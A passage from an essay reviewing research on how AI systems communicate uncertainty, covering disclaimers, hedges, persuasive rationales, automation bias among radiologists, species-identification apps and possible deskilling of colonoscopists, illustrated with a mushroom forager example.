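Some questions left out the thing they referred to, as the forager's photo leaves out the stem. Models sometimes asked for clarification, but they attempted 471 answers to such questions. They stated what they were assuming or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of those answers (5.7 per cent). That count comes from a text search, which may have missed a few unusual phrasings, but too few to change the finding that such warnings were rare.

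Medical disclaimers have also become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photos with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent for 2023 models to 1.05 per cent for 2025 models. The second figure looks too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, included disclaimers in 26 to 69 per cent of its replies, depending on image type, which would put the average for all four at about 10 per cent. The decline is still clear, since GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

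Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. A medical version of the specific referral would therefore have counted as having no disclaimer, while a confident misdiagnosis followed by "I am an AI" would have counted as having one.

### Standing disclaimers

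The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is probably the statement about uncertainty that users see most often from developers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) says such warnings are ubiquitous on the major platforms, but users often accept wrong answers anyway. The notice leaves all the checking to users and doesn't indicate which answers need it.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Those who read a general warning about possible errors followed the wrong suggestions less often, but they still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The size of that difference must depend on how often the AI was wrong. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the second mushroom reply, because a forager may be safer with no name than with a wrong name and a warning.

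*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured how far people moved towards a model's advice when estimating numbers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 100, reads advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A disclaimer about relying on the model and highlighting on the uncertain parts of the answer each made weights close to 1 less common, so fewer people adopted the advice completely. The experiment also included a reasoning task from a law school admission test, and its write-up includes the caveat that an intervention's results on one task may not carry over to another.

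Whether disclaimers lose their effect with repetition is less clear. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems such as overconfidence beneath individual replies. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour did not clearly change. The researchers designed the flags to quote the passage at issue because earlier computer security research had found that people stop noticing repeated or vague warnings.

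In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages of advice that had a disclaimer at the top, at the end or nowhere. Placement made no significant difference to how much influence people said the disclaimer had. But the measure was poor, since people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there was no disclaimer. One participant said they trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. A disclaimer meant to lower trust can evidently raise it, although a survey this small can't show how often.

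### Putting doubt into words

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people read models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They gave a random right answer a higher estimate than a random wrong one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

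Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The specific referral is also long, but it supports a warning, so its length is much less dangerous than that of a long explanation of why a mushroom is edible.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates of how likely an answer was to be right when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

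But people did not answer the questions more accurately themselves. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 39 per cent of the time if they had kept it. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are old, but the problem has little to do with which model is used. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful but has no way to find a better one is hardly better off. This is a good reason to attach a referral to a warning, except where the user can do without an answer, as the forager can.

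Hedging correct answers also does harm. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty with hedges placed by someone who knew which answers were wrong.

| Hedges | Answers with a hedge | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed by someone who knew | 36 wrong answers | 59% | 34% |
| Placed by the AI | 29 wrong answers | 57% | 41% |
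| Placed by the AI | 13 right answers | 87% | 49% |

The middle row's difference could be due to chance. If we take the figures at face value, the AI's own hedges stopped people from accepting about five of the 29 wrong answers, but also about five of the 13 right ones. That trade-off is poor for a birder but excellent for a forager.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

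Highlighting individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because they felt that somebody had already checked the answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays also calculated uncertainty in different ways, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that adding percentages to a mushroom identification will make a forager check it.

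Small changes in phrasing can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. For the forager, a plain instruction is probably better than either, because "I'm not sure, but it looks like a field mushroom" still names an edible species.

### Persuasive reasons

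People often ask a model to explain itself so they can judge its answer. Jiyoung Song and colleagues tested this with ten readers and 100 chest scans in a study published in August 2026 and described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The readers received diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT models, each with a written rationale.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions, but also more likely to accept wrong ones. A better rationale multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71, which would raise an acceptance rate of 50 per cent to about 63 per cent. Greater expertise multiplied those odds by 0.54, which would lower the same 50 per cent to about 35 per cent.

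For one patient with a growth on the chest wall, the model suggested the wrong type of tumour but described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, a good rationale for a rare fungal infection led all five readers to the right diagnosis, after three had started with a wrong one. The readers couldn't have judged from the quality of the writing which suggestion was correct.

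In another study that AuntMinnie reported, 12 doctors with different amounts of training wrote descriptions of brain scans, and models suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. The models' accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. A beginner is therefore likely to get worse suggestions, as well as being less able to reject them. The forager has both problems, so a chatbot should avoid using features the forager can't check to argue that a find is an edible species.

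Expertise only partly protects users from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an older experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

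| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real system's would be. The readings also had no real consequences. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

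The lack of a warning can also mislead people. Sánchez describes a test in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they typically found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with the AI they found only 39 per cent. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance, although the test was small and contained unusually many AI errors. A forager warned about three mushrooms may likewise assume that a fourth is safe because it came without a warning. A chatbot that identifies wild food should therefore mention the missing evidence every time, and name the particular feature so that users don't start to ignore the warning.

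Training people to be sceptical may not be enough. Sánchez reports that 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. Replacing the machine with a person doesn't remove the problem either. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Users are likely to follow whoever the chatbot sends them to, so the choice of expert matters a good deal.

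### A ranked list shown as one name

*Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps* (Truong and Van der Wal, 2024) found 250 identification apps in the app stores. After the user takes a photo or makes a recording, an app suggests either one identification or a list of probable species. The underlying classifier typically scores many species in both cases, so showing a single name is a display choice and doesn't indicate how certain the result is.

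About 90 per cent of the mushroom apps charged money, compared with about three quarters of all the apps, and only seven of the 250 had academic support. Companies may suspect that customers would rather pay for a name than for a list of doubts. This is a guess about their motives, but it would explain why an app would present an identification as certain.

A list in order of probability is less misleading than a single name, but users can still overlook a deadly species on it. For the probable grisette in the earlier calculation, the list would put the edible grisette at the top and the deadly destroying angel near the bottom. When someone plans to eat the mushroom, the app should show the deadly candidates first, whatever their probability. A chatbot that receives a result from such an app should ask for the whole list with its scores. If the app gives only one name, the chatbot should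 treat it as a possibility to check.

### If experts lose practice

Deferring to experts assumes that they will keep their skill, and one study suggests that working with AI may weaken it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

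Each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw "a genuine change in behavior". They were also surprised that the drop was larger in centres with higher starting rates. That pattern could be due to chance, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offers other explanations. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or more hurried. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The result for a patient examined without AI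 would be much the same either way, but a habit should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve doctors' ability to work without the tool. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials.

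A larger prospective study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
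|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, so there is little sign that they learned anything from the AI. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study may have been too small to detect some changes.

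Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That is only mildly comforting, because most hospitals that adopt such a tool intend to keep it.

Neither study involved mycologists or birders, and colonoscopy differs from naming species. But if the effect occurs elsewhere, it could reinforce itself. As experts got worse, the model would outperform them more often, so they would see fewer cases and get less practice. Learners who relied on AI from the start might never acquire the skill.

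Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A developer setting a referral policy also needs the record of how doctors do without AI, because an accuracy figure from before experts began using AI may overstate how well they would judge a case alone today.
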